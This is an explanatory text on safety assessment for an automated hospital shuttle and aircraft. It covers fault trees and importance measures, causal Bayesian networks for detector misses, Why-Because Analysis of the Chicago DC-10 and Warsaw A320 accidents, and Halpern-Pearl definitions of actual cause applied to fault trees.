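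A moving shuttle also receives a new image many times a second, which gives each detector many chances to detect a person, but these chances are not necessarily independent. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment that reran some of Knight and Leveson's programs on slightly altered inputs after a failure. The probability of another failure ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. Repeated images may therefore help when the problem is a brief reflection, but do almost nothing when the network has not learned to recognise a type of person.

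A different kind of sensor is more promising. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so low sun should affect it differently from a camera, and the covariance between their misses may be small in those conditions. Both may perform badly in fog. The benefit also disappears if both signals pass through one faulty program before they reach the brakes. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for filtering data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow. That software had no diverse backup.

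The firm might also add a simple emergency brake that stops the shuttle for any object close ahead, without trying to classify it. Engineers could perhaps prove that the brake's few lines of logic are correct. But Littlewood and Rushby's bound requires the whole channel to be free of design faults, and this channel includes a sensor that may receive too weak a reflection from someone in a wet black coat. So the firm could defend only a failure rate for each channel, and it would have to find out how often the same rain also stops the camera from seeing.

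## Modelling how failures arise before they happen

To estimate how often rain defeats both the shuttle's camera and its emergency brake, the firm needs a model of how separate problems combine into an accident. The traditional model is the fault tree, which came out of American aerospace and missile programmes in the 1960s. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards through its causes to basic events that the analyst does not break down further. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough to produce the event above, and an AND gate joins events that must all occur to produce it.

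*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from calculating such risks until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up these methods of calculating risk after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the US nuclear regulator published what became the standard guide, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

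### A fault tree for a pressure tank

The classic example in the NASA handbook is a pump that takes 60 seconds to fill a pressure tank. When the tank is full, a pressure switch opens, a relay called K2 loses power, and K2's contacts open and stop the pump. In case the pressure switch sticks, a timer opens after 60 seconds another relay, K1, which also cuts power to K2. An operator starts the system by briefly pressing a start switch.

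The top event is that the tank bursts after pumping starts. Slightly shortened, the tree grows as follows.

1. The tank bursts if its wall is defective OR the pump runs for more than 60 seconds.
2. The pump runs too long if K2's contacts weld shut OR K2 keeps receiving power.
3. K2 keeps receiving power if the pressure switch sticks closed AND the emergency cut-off fails.
4. The cut-off fails if the timer does not trip OR K1's contacts weld shut OR the start switch stays closed.

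A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, where every event in the set is needed. This tree has five. Two contain a single event, either a defective wall or K2 welding shut. The other three each combine a stuck pressure switch with one of the three faults in the cut-off. The list shows that the timer is no help if K2 welds shut, because it stops the pump only by cutting the power to K2. This weakness is easy to miss in the description of the system.

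To estimate the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds the results. Suppose that, over a year, the wall fails with probability 10⁻⁶, the pressure switch and the timer with probability 10⁻³ each, and K1, K2 and the start switch with probability 10⁻⁴ each. Then:

P(tank bursts) ≈ 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ × (10⁻³ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻⁴

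K2 accounts for about 98% of this. The sum is slightly too high because it counts a year in which two cut sets occur as two bursts, but this hardly matters when the basic events are rare. Some large trees have over a million minimal cut sets, so the software usually ignores the least likely ones.

### Deciding what to improve

Importance measures rank the basic events. The Birnbaum importance of an event is the rate at which the top event becomes more likely as the basic event does. If the basic events are independent, it equals:

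P(top event | basic event occurs) − P(top event | basic event does not occur)

Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the top event would become less likely if the basic event never occurred:

P(top event) / P(top event | basic event does not occur)

The two measures can lead to very different decisions. K2 and the tank wall both have a Birnbaum importance of almost 1, because either can burst the tank by itself. But the risk reduction worth is about 46 for K2 and only 1.01 for the wall, because the wall almost never fails. A stronger wall would therefore be a waste of money. A second relay in series with K2 would reduce the probability of a burst to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, provided that no common cause, such as a power surge, welds both relays.

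These rankings are often more reliable than the total probability. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top-event probability. The importances often differ by orders of magnitude, so better data would rarely change the order. This matters because the data can be poor. The handbook's sample of Space Shuttle failure rates lists an external leak from a certain burst disk at 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, with an error factor of 15 on either side of the median, although the entry records no failures and no hours of exposure.

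### What the tree assumes

A fault tree gives the right answer only if its list of events is complete. The handbook warns that a tree covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic. The tank example omits pipes and wiring for simplicity, and analysts usually omit them from real trees too, because they seldom fail. If an omitted fault had a 10⁻³ probability of bursting the tank, the true probability would be about eleven times the calculated one.

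The events also have only two states, which suits a relay that either opens or doesn't, but not rain, which varies in intensity. The gates are fixed, so the same inputs always produce the same output. Under the handbook's "No Miracles" rule, an overfilled tank always bursts. That is a sensible precaution for tanks, but heavy rain doesn't always make a camera miss a pedestrian.

Finally, the usual calculation assumes that the basic events are independent. This assumption matters much more at AND gates than at OR gates. Adding the probabilities at an OR gate never underestimates the true probability, even if the events are dependent. At an AND gate, the true probability can be far higher than the product, as it can for the shuttle's two detectors.

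Extensions of fault trees relax some of these assumptions. Dynamic fault trees account for the order in which components fail, and *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) generalises a method for trees whose basic events depend on one another. Ordinary fault trees still suit hardware with a precise specification, but they are much less suitable for a camera operating in the rain.

### Observing and intervening

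Engineers also use models to predict what a design change would do. Two trees with identical minimal cut sets are not always interchangeable for this purpose. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) point out in *Actual causality in fault trees* that the events in the middle of a tree represent real events or subsystems that somebody can act on. We could rewrite the tank's tree as a list of its five cut sets and get the same probability, but the list would leave out the event "K2 keeps receiving power", which a manual stop button could prevent.

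Bayesian networks can model such changes with fewer assumptions. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Its parents are the variables with arrows into it. A gate is a table containing only zeros and ones, so Bayesian networks generalise fault trees, as *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) notes. A network can also include several grades of rain, give heavy rain an 8% chance of causing a miss, and let the same rain affect two sensors. It drops three of the fault tree's assumptions, but it still needs a complete list of the relevant causes.

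In an ordinary Bayesian network, the arrows need not run from causes to effects. A network can fit the data equally well whether its arrow runs from light to detection or from detection to light. In a causal Bayesian network, every arrow runs from a cause to its effect. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters. If we observe that a camera has missed an object, we have some reason to think that the light was poor, but if we alter the software so that it reports a miss, the light stays the same.

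The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose theory they use, writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x from outside. To represent it in the network, we delete the arrows into X, fix its value and leave everything else unchanged. Nothing in a fault tree causes its basic events, so observing a basic event and setting it by intervention give the same probability for the outcome. The two probabilities can differ when X and the outcome share a cause.

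### A fix that increases the number of missed objects

Gansch and colleagues illustrate this with a camera-based object detector. An object's luminance (how much light comes from it) affects whether the detector finds it. The weather affects both the luminance and the detector, so it is a confounder. In their model, it is sunny 60% of the time, rainy 30% and snowy 10%. When luminance is high, the detector misses 4% of objects in sun, 8% in rain and 10.5% in snow.

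Sunny weather accounts for 82.5% of the scenes with high luminance, rain for 15% and snow for 2.5%. The miss rate that an engineer would observe in those scenes is therefore:

P(miss | high) = 0.825 × 4% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.025 × 10.5% ≈ 4.76%

If somebody sets the luminance to high whatever the weather, the weather keeps its usual frequencies:

P(miss | do(high)) = 0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%

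The same calculation for the other levels, using their probability tables, gives opposite advice about brightness.

| Luminance | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

An engineer who relied on the observed rates would brighten the images before they reach the detector. In the model, this raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. According to the causal figures, medium brightness is best. A filter that changes a tenth of the dark images and two-fifths of the bright ones to medium brightness lowers the miss rate to 5.39%.

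Gansch and colleagues constructed these data, so the example shows that engineers could make this mistake, but not how often they do. The effects are also small. Out of 10,000 objects, the detector misses about 550 with no filter, 566 with the harmful filter and 539 with the better one.

The model also assumes that brightening an image in software has the same effect as more light on the object. That is doubtful, because software cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. The engineer could test the filter's effect by running the detector on the same recorded images with and without it, which would take little effort and would not need a causal graph.

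Calculating an intervention's effect from ordinary observations is more useful when an experiment would be dangerous. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, point out that nobody could justify making black ice on a public road to study its effects. Experiments on a test track are safer, but their results, like those from the shuttle firm's dummy, carry over to traffic only if the causes work in the same way in both places.

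### Comparing the tree with the network

A second constructed example from Gansch and colleagues compares a fault tree with a causal network for a vehicle with two different sensors. When the system misses an object, both sensors have almost always missed it. The first sensor has trouble with small objects and hidden ones, and the second with dense traffic and distant objects. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. In the network, dense traffic also hides objects from the first sensor, and small objects are hidden more often than large ones.

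The table gives the Birnbaum importance of each condition in units of 10⁻⁴. Gansch and colleagues calculated the first two columns, and the third follows from their probability tables.

| Condition | Fault tree | Network, observing | Network, intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant object | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Small object | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Largely hidden object | 3.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Dense traffic | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

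Hidden objects rank third in importance in the fault tree. In the network, they rank first when we only observe them but last when we intervene to hide them. The rankings differ because traffic is often dense when an object is largely hidden, and dense traffic impairs the other sensor too. The system misses about 5.8 in 10,000 largely hidden objects, but would miss only 3.7 in 10,000 if something hid objects regardless of the traffic. An engineer who used the observational ranking would therefore start with the condition that has the least effect. The importance measures used for fault trees have a causal meaning when the basic events are independent, but they can lose it when engineers apply them to a network.

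The tree and the network rank the factors in broadly the same order by risk reduction worth, but they differ on the size of the benefit. The tree assigns an infinite value to both dense traffic and distant objects because its second sensor fails only when traffic is dense and the object is distant, so keeping the vehicle out of dense traffic would eliminate every miss. In the network, the second sensor sometimes fails in light traffic too, so the value for dense traffic is 3.6, meaning that avoiding it would prevent about 72% of misses. A safety case that relied on the tree could greatly overstate the benefit of a rule against driving in dense traffic.

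The network can also separate the routes through which a cause acts. About 82% of the effect of dense traffic, compared with light traffic, comes through the second sensor alone and 2% through hidden objects alone. The rest arises only when both act together. If the figures were real, the firm should improve the second sensor's performance in traffic before addressing hidden objects. Gansch and colleagues say the approach still needs to be tested on data from a real system.

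### Where the arrows come from

These calculations depend on the graph being right. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to learn the probabilities from data, because experts' estimates of probabilities are prone to bias. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly relies on expert knowledge and additional experiments to decide which variables in a hazard scenario directly depend on each other. One of its examples is an easily overlooked dependence between how well a vehicle tracks others and how badly a collision injures people, which arises because protection against injury may work differently in a collision with a truck than in one with a car.

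Engineers can also use such a graph to decide what to measure. Koopmann and colleagues drew one for slippery roads and used it to find out how to estimate the effect of low friction on danger. One sufficient set of measurements consists of friction, danger and nine other variables, including tyre temperature, tyre pressure, speed and planned steering. Under the rule they used, the back-door criterion, the other variables must block every path by which a common cause could link friction with danger, and friction must not affect any of them.

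Measuring more variables is not always safer. Suppose that ice and bad brakes each cause crashes but are unrelated to each other. Among crashed cars, those with good brakes will more often have hit ice than those with bad brakes, because something must have caused the crash. An analyst who looked only at crashes could wrongly conclude that having good brakes makes a car more likely to hit ice.

Some researchers learn the arrows from data instead. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that the causal graph of a real system is often unknown, so it discovers the graph from observations. But observations alone may not settle the direction of an arrow, as in the example of light and detection. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) learned a graph of driving variables and then simulated interventions on them.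 Variables describing sideways motion had the strongest effects on the predicted manoeuvre, and the paper concludes that the results support a causal reading of the graph. This support is weak, both because sideways motion is part of changing lanes and because the simulation used the same graph, so any arrow that points the wrong way in the graph also points the wrong way in the simulation.

### Testing the graph

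An assessor can test a graph by checking its missing arrows, since each represents an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. In the two-sensor network, no arrow or common cause connects traffic density with object size, so the two should vary independently in recorded drives. If city centres have both dense traffic and many pedestrians, who are small objects, density and size will vary together, and the graph needs another arrow or another variable.

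A causal model can match the observed frequencies and still be wrong. Koopmann and colleagues constructed two models of heavy rain and braking distance, one standing for reality and the other for an expert's attempt to model it. The models gave heavy rain different causes but the same overall frequency, so comparing frequencies did not reveal the difference, but comparing how the variables depended on one another did. Even a graph that passes this stricter check may be wrong, since different graphs can imply the same dependencies. A better test is to predict the result of an intervention and then carry it out. For example, the firm could predict the detector's miss rate on brightened images, then brighten the images and measure the actual rate.

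All of these tests can miss a cause that nobody thought of. If the engineer had left the weather out of the first example, no arrow would enter luminance, so there would be nothing to adjust for, and the calculated P(miss | do(high)) would be 4.76%, the same as the observed rate. The engineer would choose the harmful filter and could describe the choice as the result of a causal analysis. More data would only make the wrong figure more precise. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the same point about models that vehicles and robots use to predict their surroundings, where better calibration of the probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model leaves out.

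Omitting a failure mode from a fault tree always makes the top event look less likely than it is, so the assessor knows the direction of the error. But omitting a common cause from a network can make a safety measure look either better or worse than it is. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the network contains every important common cause, just as it needs evidence that the hazard log is complete.

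### Real images and vehicles in operation

Recent work has begun to use real data, though mostly for single components. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a detector on a large public collection of driving images and estimated its performance separately for each combination of weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of the 24,650 people labelled in the test images. It found the same share on clear days, but 58% on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk.

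The problem barely affects the overall figure because fog is so rare in the data. Even if the detector had missed all 22 people, the overall figure would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points. But 22 people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 22 results are independent, the true rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. Herd and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a reason either to test more in fog or to keep the vehicle out of it.

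These estimates come from observation, which is appropriate for deciding whether the shuttle should run in fog, because that decision does not involve changing the weather. They do not show which change to the detector would help. Herd and colleagues also doubt that engineers can build a sound statistical model of a whole driving system. They consider a system-wide Bayesian network particularly hard to build and maintain, and prefer separate models for components, with other kinds of argument for the rest of the safety case.

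Other researchers use networks while the vehicle is operating. *CRRL* (2026) describes a network meant to help a vehicle recover after a failure. Experts drew the arrows between variables such as throttle, steering and speed, and the probabilities came from driving logs.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) turns a fault tree for automated valet parking into a Bayesian network. Each event becomes a variable, and each gate becomes a conditional probability table. As the car drives, its sensors supply the current rain, fog, light and speed, and the network updates its estimate of how far to trust the object detector.

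This is a proof of concept, and experts supply most of the initial probabilities. The converted network also keeps the tree's assumptions. If the tree has no connection between rain and poor light, the network won't have one until somebody adds the arrow. A similar network on the hospital shuttle could signal it to slow down in fog. But if nobody had included a variable for dirt on the camera lens, the network would compute the same confidence in the detector after a lorry splashed mud on the lens.

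## Establishing what caused a particular accident

An accident can reveal a cause that was missing from the models in a safety case, or a gap in an argument that the certifier accepted. Somebody then has to decide what to change, and a change is justified only if it removes a cause.

In 1979, an engine broke away from the left wing of a DC-10 taking off from Chicago. The slats on that wing, which provide extra lift at low speed, then retracted. The wing stalled, and the aircraft rolled and crashed, killing everyone on board. During certification, the manufacturer had demonstrated that the DC-10 could fly with its slats extended on one side only. Simulator tests after the accident confirmed this, as long as the aircraft stayed above the left wing's new stall speed of 159 knots. But the separation had also disabled the systems that warn of a stall and of uneven slats. The pilots did not know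 that the stall speed had risen, and they slowed down, as the procedure for an engine failure required.

The official statement of probable cause mentioned the slats and the lost warnings but not that the pilots had flown too slowly for the damaged wing. Ladkin and Loer, in *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, point out that the explanation fails without that fact. The retracted slats did not make a stall inevitable, and losing a warning system cannot by itself stall a wing. The manufacturer told the public that no design deficiency had caused the accident and that the redundancy of its stall warning exceeded industry standards.

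The investigators recommended that, if certification relied on showing that an aircraft was controllable with uneven slats, the systems that warned pilots about the slats and the stall should be completely redundant. The manufacturer's demonstration had been sound evidence that the aircraft was controllable, but concluding that it was therefore safe assumed that the pilots would know what had happened to the wing.

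### Why-Because Analysis

Peter Ladkin and his colleagues at the University of Bielefeld developed Why-Because Analysis to make such omissions easier to find. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* and Ladkin and Loer's paper describe the procedure, which works roughly as follows.

1. List the facts that may have contributed to the accident. An investigators' narrative typically yields between 20 and 150.
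2. Identify the accident event, meaning the deaths, injuries and damage.
3. Look for the immediate causes of that event, then for their causes, and so on. Check each link with the counterfactual test.
4. Check that the causes found for each event are together sufficient to explain it, and add whatever is missing.
5. Draw the result as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

The counterfactual test comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who credited the idea to David Hume. Suppose that A and B both happened. A is a necessary causal factor of B if B could not have happened without A, had everything else stayed the same. Lewis made "everything else stayed the same" more precise by considering the nearest possible world without A, the one that differs least from what actually happened.

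The sufficiency check in step 4 reveals the gap in the DC-10 statement. The check is whether the listed causes could all have been present without a stall, and they could have been if the pilots had flown faster.

How finely to divide a causal chain is partly a matter of choice. Ladkin (1996) discusses an accident to the X-31, an experimental aircraft, in which ice blocked the tube that measures airspeed. He had written that the ice caused the loss of control. An engineer replied that the ice caused the loss of airspeed data, and that this loss caused the loss of control. A pilot can control an ordinary light aircraft without airspeed data, but the X-31 could not fly without it. Dividing the link in two separates the loss of data, which can happen to most aircraft, from the X-31's dependence on that data, which is the design weakness a certifier needs to know about.

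Even if every link in a causal chain passes the test, the first event may not have caused the last. In Ladkin's example, an overweight man loses weight by running a marathon in the heat. Losing weight normally improves his health, but losing it through dehydration does not. An investigator therefore has to test a claimed root cause directly against the accident.

The method also includes a formal proof that the graph is correct and reasonably complete, although the Bielefeld research group RVS says most users do without it. The proof cannot show that the list of facts is complete. Ladkin and Loer concede that pure logic cannot rule out even absurd causes, such as little green men playing with matches inside a fuel tank.

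### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain as a storm front crossed the airfield. Controllers had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual recommended. The wind had also shifted to a tailwind, which was about 18 knots at touchdown, above the aircraft's limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly to counter a crosswind, and only the right main wheels touched the runway at first.

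The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) includes data from the flight recorder.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main wheels touch |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main wheels touch; spoilers and reverse thrust begin to deploy |
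| 13 | 1,830 m | 136 knots | Wheel brakes take effect |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| 34 | 2,890 m | 58 knots | Aircraft hits an earth bank |

The impact killed one of the pilots. The aircraft caught fire, and a passenger who had lost consciousness died from the smoke.

Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. On the A320, they extended only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required both shock absorbers to be compressed. These conditions prevent deployment in flight, which could cause a crash. For nine seconds the left leg carried too little weight, and the pilots could not override the conditions.

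The aircraft had no technical defect, and its braking logic worked as its designers intended. The problem would now be called a functional insufficiency. A search for broken components would not have found it, but it appears in the graph that Höhl and Ladkin (1997) drew from the official report. A simplified version of the part of the graph that leads to the collision follows.

- The aircraft hit the bank because it overran the runway and because the bank was in its path.
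- It overran because it landed too fast, because the approach was unstable and because braking was late.
- Spoilers and reverse thrust were late because there was too little weight on the wheels, because the logic required that weight, because the crew expected the system to behave differently and because of the way they landed.
- The wheel brakes were late because the tyres were sliding on water.
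- The speed was high because the crew expected windshear and followed the recommended procedure for it.

(The official report describes the condition for the wheel brakes in two inconsistent ways, so the explanation for their delay is less certain than the one for the spoilers.)

The braking logic probably passes the counterfactual test, but not by much. If one compressed shock absorber had been enough to deploy the spoilers and reverse thrust, the aircraft could have started to brake 755 m earlier, although at a higher speed. Stopping from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, and v was 87.5 m/s at first contact. The recorded speeds between the touchdown of the left wheels and the end of the runway give an average deceleration of about 1.9 m/s², while the investigators give 2.1 m/s² for the rollout. With these figures, the aircraft would have stopped between about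 2,590 and 2,760 m, just before the end of the 2,800 m runway, so slightly worse braking would change the answer.

Leyman (1996) points out in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that nobody can judge whether an effect of software was important without such figures. The same applies to the crew's speed. According to the aircraft's manual, a landing at the normal speed, with a 10-knot tailwind and 6 mm of water on the runway, would have taken 1,964 m. A landing within the limits would have left more than 800 m to spare, which gives some support to the investigators' emphasis on how the crew flew.

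The official statement of cause attributes the accident to the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions" and adds that the braking design and gaps in the manual also affected the crew's actions. It mentions neither the earth bank nor the condition of the runway surface. Höhl and Ladkin call this omission a mistake in reasoning, since the body of the report describes both. The bank stood 90 m beyond the runway, and the investigators calculated that the aircraft needed about 310 m to stop. With clear ground beyond the runway, the overrun might not have injured anyone.

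The omission affected the remedies. The investigators recommended that the authorities describe the bank in Poland's official guide to its airports, but did not recommend that they consider moving it. Höhl and Ladkin note that the Polish authorities were responsible for the bank, the runway and the investigation, but draw no conclusion from this.

### Where the counterfactual test fails

The Bielefeld analysis of the deaths and damage at Warsaw contains 25 links, and by its own count 24 pass the test. The exception is the link from the fire to the aircraft damage. The impact had already damaged the aircraft, so it would have been damaged without the fire. Yet the fire burned out most of the cabin. The damage is overdetermined, meaning that each of two causes was sufficient for it. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* tries dividing the damage into fire damage and impact damage, but this only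 moves the problem to the next link. It advises recognising such cases in advance and establishing the causal relation by other means, which is sensible but leaves the investigator without a test.

The counterfactual test can also give no clear answer, as with whether the passenger would have survived if he had not inhaled carbon monoxide. For the cabin to be free of the gas, the fire would have had to be much smaller or absent, and so the impact gentler or absent, and then he might not have been unconscious. The nearest possible world without the gas is so different from what happened that the analysis relies on the pathologist's finding instead.

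Pre-emption is another difficulty. It occurs when one cause produces the effect before another sufficient cause can act. Suppose a technician forgets to reconnect the hospital shuttle's brake controller after a service. Someone has also fitted the wrong fuse, which would have blown as soon as current reached it. The shuttle fails to brake and hits a gate. If the technician had reconnected the controller, the fuse would have blown and the shuttle would still have hit the gate, so the technician's mistake fails the test. The wrong fuse fails it too, because with the right fuse the controller would still have been disconnected. Neither mistake counts as a cause under the test, although the disconnected controller plainly caused the collision.

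These cases matter in safety engineering because redundancy produces them. The more ways a system has to survive a single failure, the more failures an investigator is likely to find after an accident, and the less likely it is that avoiding any one of them would have prevented the accident.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of an actual cause that handles such cases. It requires a causal model M, in which an equation determines each variable from others, and a context u, which fixes the external circumstances of the accident. (M, u) ⊨ φ means that the statement φ is true in the model under those circumstances. The prefix [Y ← y] means that the statement after it holds after an intervention that sets Y to y, like do(Y = y) in the causal networks above.

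Caltais and colleagues restate three versions of the definition of actual cause from Halpern's 2016 book. In all three, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions.

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The supposed cause and the effect both happened.
- AC2: under some permitted change to other variables, the effect depends on X. The versions differ in what they permit.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

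The original version of AC2 divides the model's internal variables into two groups. Z contains X and the variables through which it acts, and W contains the rest. There must be some other value x′ for X, and some setting w for W, such that:

(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z without X

Here z\* stands for the actual values of the variables in Z′. Part (a) is the counterfactual test, except that the investigator may also change other things, for example by removing a second sufficient cause, to find out whether X would then make a difference. Part (b) restricts these changes by requiring that, with them in place, X still produces the effect even if any of the variables through which it acts return to their actual values.

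The updated version makes part (b) stricter. The effect must still occur if the investigator makes only some of the changes to W:

(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z without X

The modified version drops part (b) and allows no invented circumstances. The investigator may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values w\* that they actually had:

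(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ

The shuttle's fuse never blew. If we hold that fact fixed and reconnect the controller, the shuttle brakes, so the technician's mistake is an actual cause under the modified version. It is also a cause under the other two, because Halpern proved that every part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the original version and part of a cause under the updated version. The wrong fuse is not a cause under any of them. In the original version, for example, it passes part (a) if we imagine the controller connected, but it fails part (b) once we return the fuse to its actual, unblown state.

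### A lock that would not open

Caltais and colleagues apply the definitions to fault trees. Their example is the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht. An underwater camera at a lock streams video online, and members of the public can ring a virtual bell when they see fish waiting. The operator can also watch the video directly. The lock fails to open for the fish if the electricity fails, or if the alert fails because neither the public nor the operator acts:

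lock fails = electricity fails OR (public fails AND operator fails)

Suppose that all three basic events have occurred. None passes the simple counterfactual test. With the electricity restored, nobody would have raised the alert, and with the public or the operator paying attention, there would still have been no electricity. The Halpern-Pearl definitions identify these causes among the basic events:

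| Definition | Actual causes |
|---|---|
| Original | Electricity; public; operator (each a separate cause) |
| Updated | Electricity; public; operator (each a separate cause) |
| Modified | Electricity and public together; electricity and operator together |

Under the original version, the public's failure is a cause because it would have made the difference if the electricity had been working and the operator had still failed. It is also a cause under the updated version, because the lock also stays shut if we make only some of these changes. Under the modified version, we cannot assume working electricity as a background condition, so the electricity has to be part of the cause.

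The paper's worked example for the modified version instead names the public and the operator together. This is a slip, because even if both had acted, the lock would still have failed without electricity, and Theorem 7 gives the answer shown in the table.

The tree has two minimal cut sets, one containing only the electricity failure and the other containing the failures of the public and the operator. Cut sets describe ways the lock could fail rather than what happened on a particular day, but they are closely related to actual causes. Caltais and colleagues prove that every event in a minimal cut set that has fully occurred is an actual cause under the original and updated versions. The converse holds if no event in the tree feeds into more than one gate, or if the tree is a list of its minimal cut sets. If the only basic events that occurred are those of one minimal cut set, each is a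 cause by itself under all three versions.

A modified cause contains at least one event from every minimal cut set that occurred. It is a minimal set of failures whose absence would have kept the system working. This is probably the most useful of the three versions for choosing a remedy. The original version correctly identifies the electricity failure as a cause, but the lock would still have been closed that day if the city had repaired only the power supply. The modified version shows that at least two failures had to be prevented.

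### Equivalent trees with different causes

Suppose now that the operator was watching, but the electricity and the public failed. An engineer might draw the tree differently:

lock fails = (electricity fails OR public fails) AND (electricity fails OR operator fails)

This formula is true in exactly the same cases as the earlier one, so the two trees have the same minimal cut sets. But the original definition gives different causes for them. In the first tree, the public's failure can affect the lock only through the event "alert fails". The operator was watching, so that event did not occur, and the public's failure is not a cause. In the second tree, the public's failure acts through the event "electricity or public fails", which did occur, so the original definition counts it as a cause.

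This result makes sense because the trees can describe different equipment. The first tree would suit a lock whose gates need electricity to move, and the second would suit a lock whose two alert channels need electricity to carry a signal. In the second case, the public's inattention was one of two reasons why no signal came from the public. Caltais and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage, because an event in the middle of a tree might occur for a reason that the analyst has left out.

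Under the updated definition, the public's failure is not a cause in either tree, because the lock would have opened if the electricity had been restored and nothing else had changed. But the paper gives another pair of equivalent trees for which the updated definition also gives different causes, and in one of them the causes include an event that can never affect whether the system fails. Under the modified definition, equivalent trees of AND and OR gates always have the same causes among their basic events.

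That guarantee does not extend to the shuttle. Its brakes fail if the controller is disconnected or the fuse blows, and the fuse blows only if it is the wrong type and the controller is connected. This is logically equivalent to "disconnected OR wrong fuse", which is how an engineer would draw the fault tree. That simpler model has no variable for whether the fuse blew, and under the modified definition the two mistakes are a joint cause. An ordinary fault tree cannot represent one failure preventing another, so an investigator who relied on it could not use the intact fuse, which is the most informative evidence in the wreck.

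The definitions also differ in how hard they are to apply by computer. Caltais and colleagues prove (Theorem 10) that checking whether a given set of events is an actual cause in a fault tree is NP-complete for the original and updated versions, so every known method can take exponentially long on the worst trees. For the modified version, the time for this check grows at most with the square of the tree's size, though finding all the causes can still take exponential time. (The list of contributions in the paper's introduction swaps the results for the updated and modified versions, but the proofs agree with the theorem.) For general yes-or-no models, checking is NP-complete for the original and modified versions and harder still for the updated one, so restricting the model to a fault tree makes the check easier for both later versions.

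### Normal conditions and blame

All three definitions take the causal model as given, so somebody has to choose its variables and decide what would have happened if the facts had been different. This is probably a bigger obstacle than computing speed in an inquiry like the one at Warsaw, which involved a few dozen facts.

The Main Commission compared the flight with a "normal landing" and concluded that the basic differences were the higher ground speed and the late touchdown, both of which lead back to the crew. Comparing Warsaw with an airport that has clear ground beyond the runway would have drawn attention to the earth bank, and comparing the aircraft with one whose pilots can override the braking logic would have drawn attention to the design. The crew's speed and the bank pass the counterfactual test, and the braking logic probably does, so the test cannot justify calling one of them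 the cause and the others conditions. Höhl and Ladkin quote John Stuart Mill, who wrote that philosophically we have no right to make that distinction.

The answer also depends on what replaces the removed factor. The calculation above replaced the braking logic with a version that needed only one compressed shock absorber, whereas the Main Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. An override would have helped only if the crew had used it within seconds, and they might not have, because the bounce of the right wheels had given them the false impression that both legs were down. Either change could also make it easier for the spoilers or reverse thrust to deploy in the air, so a certifier would have to weigh the overruns it prevents against the crashes it might cause.

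Investigators often select as causes the things that people can correct. Ladkin quotes a US Air Force instruction that counts an act, omission, condition or circumstance as a cause if correcting it would prevent the accident or reduce the harm. This definition suits certification because it ties each cause to a possible remedy. But an airline can retrain its pilots, a manufacturer can change the braking logic, and an airport authority can move a bank, so whoever lists the causes is also, in effect, deciding who has to act.

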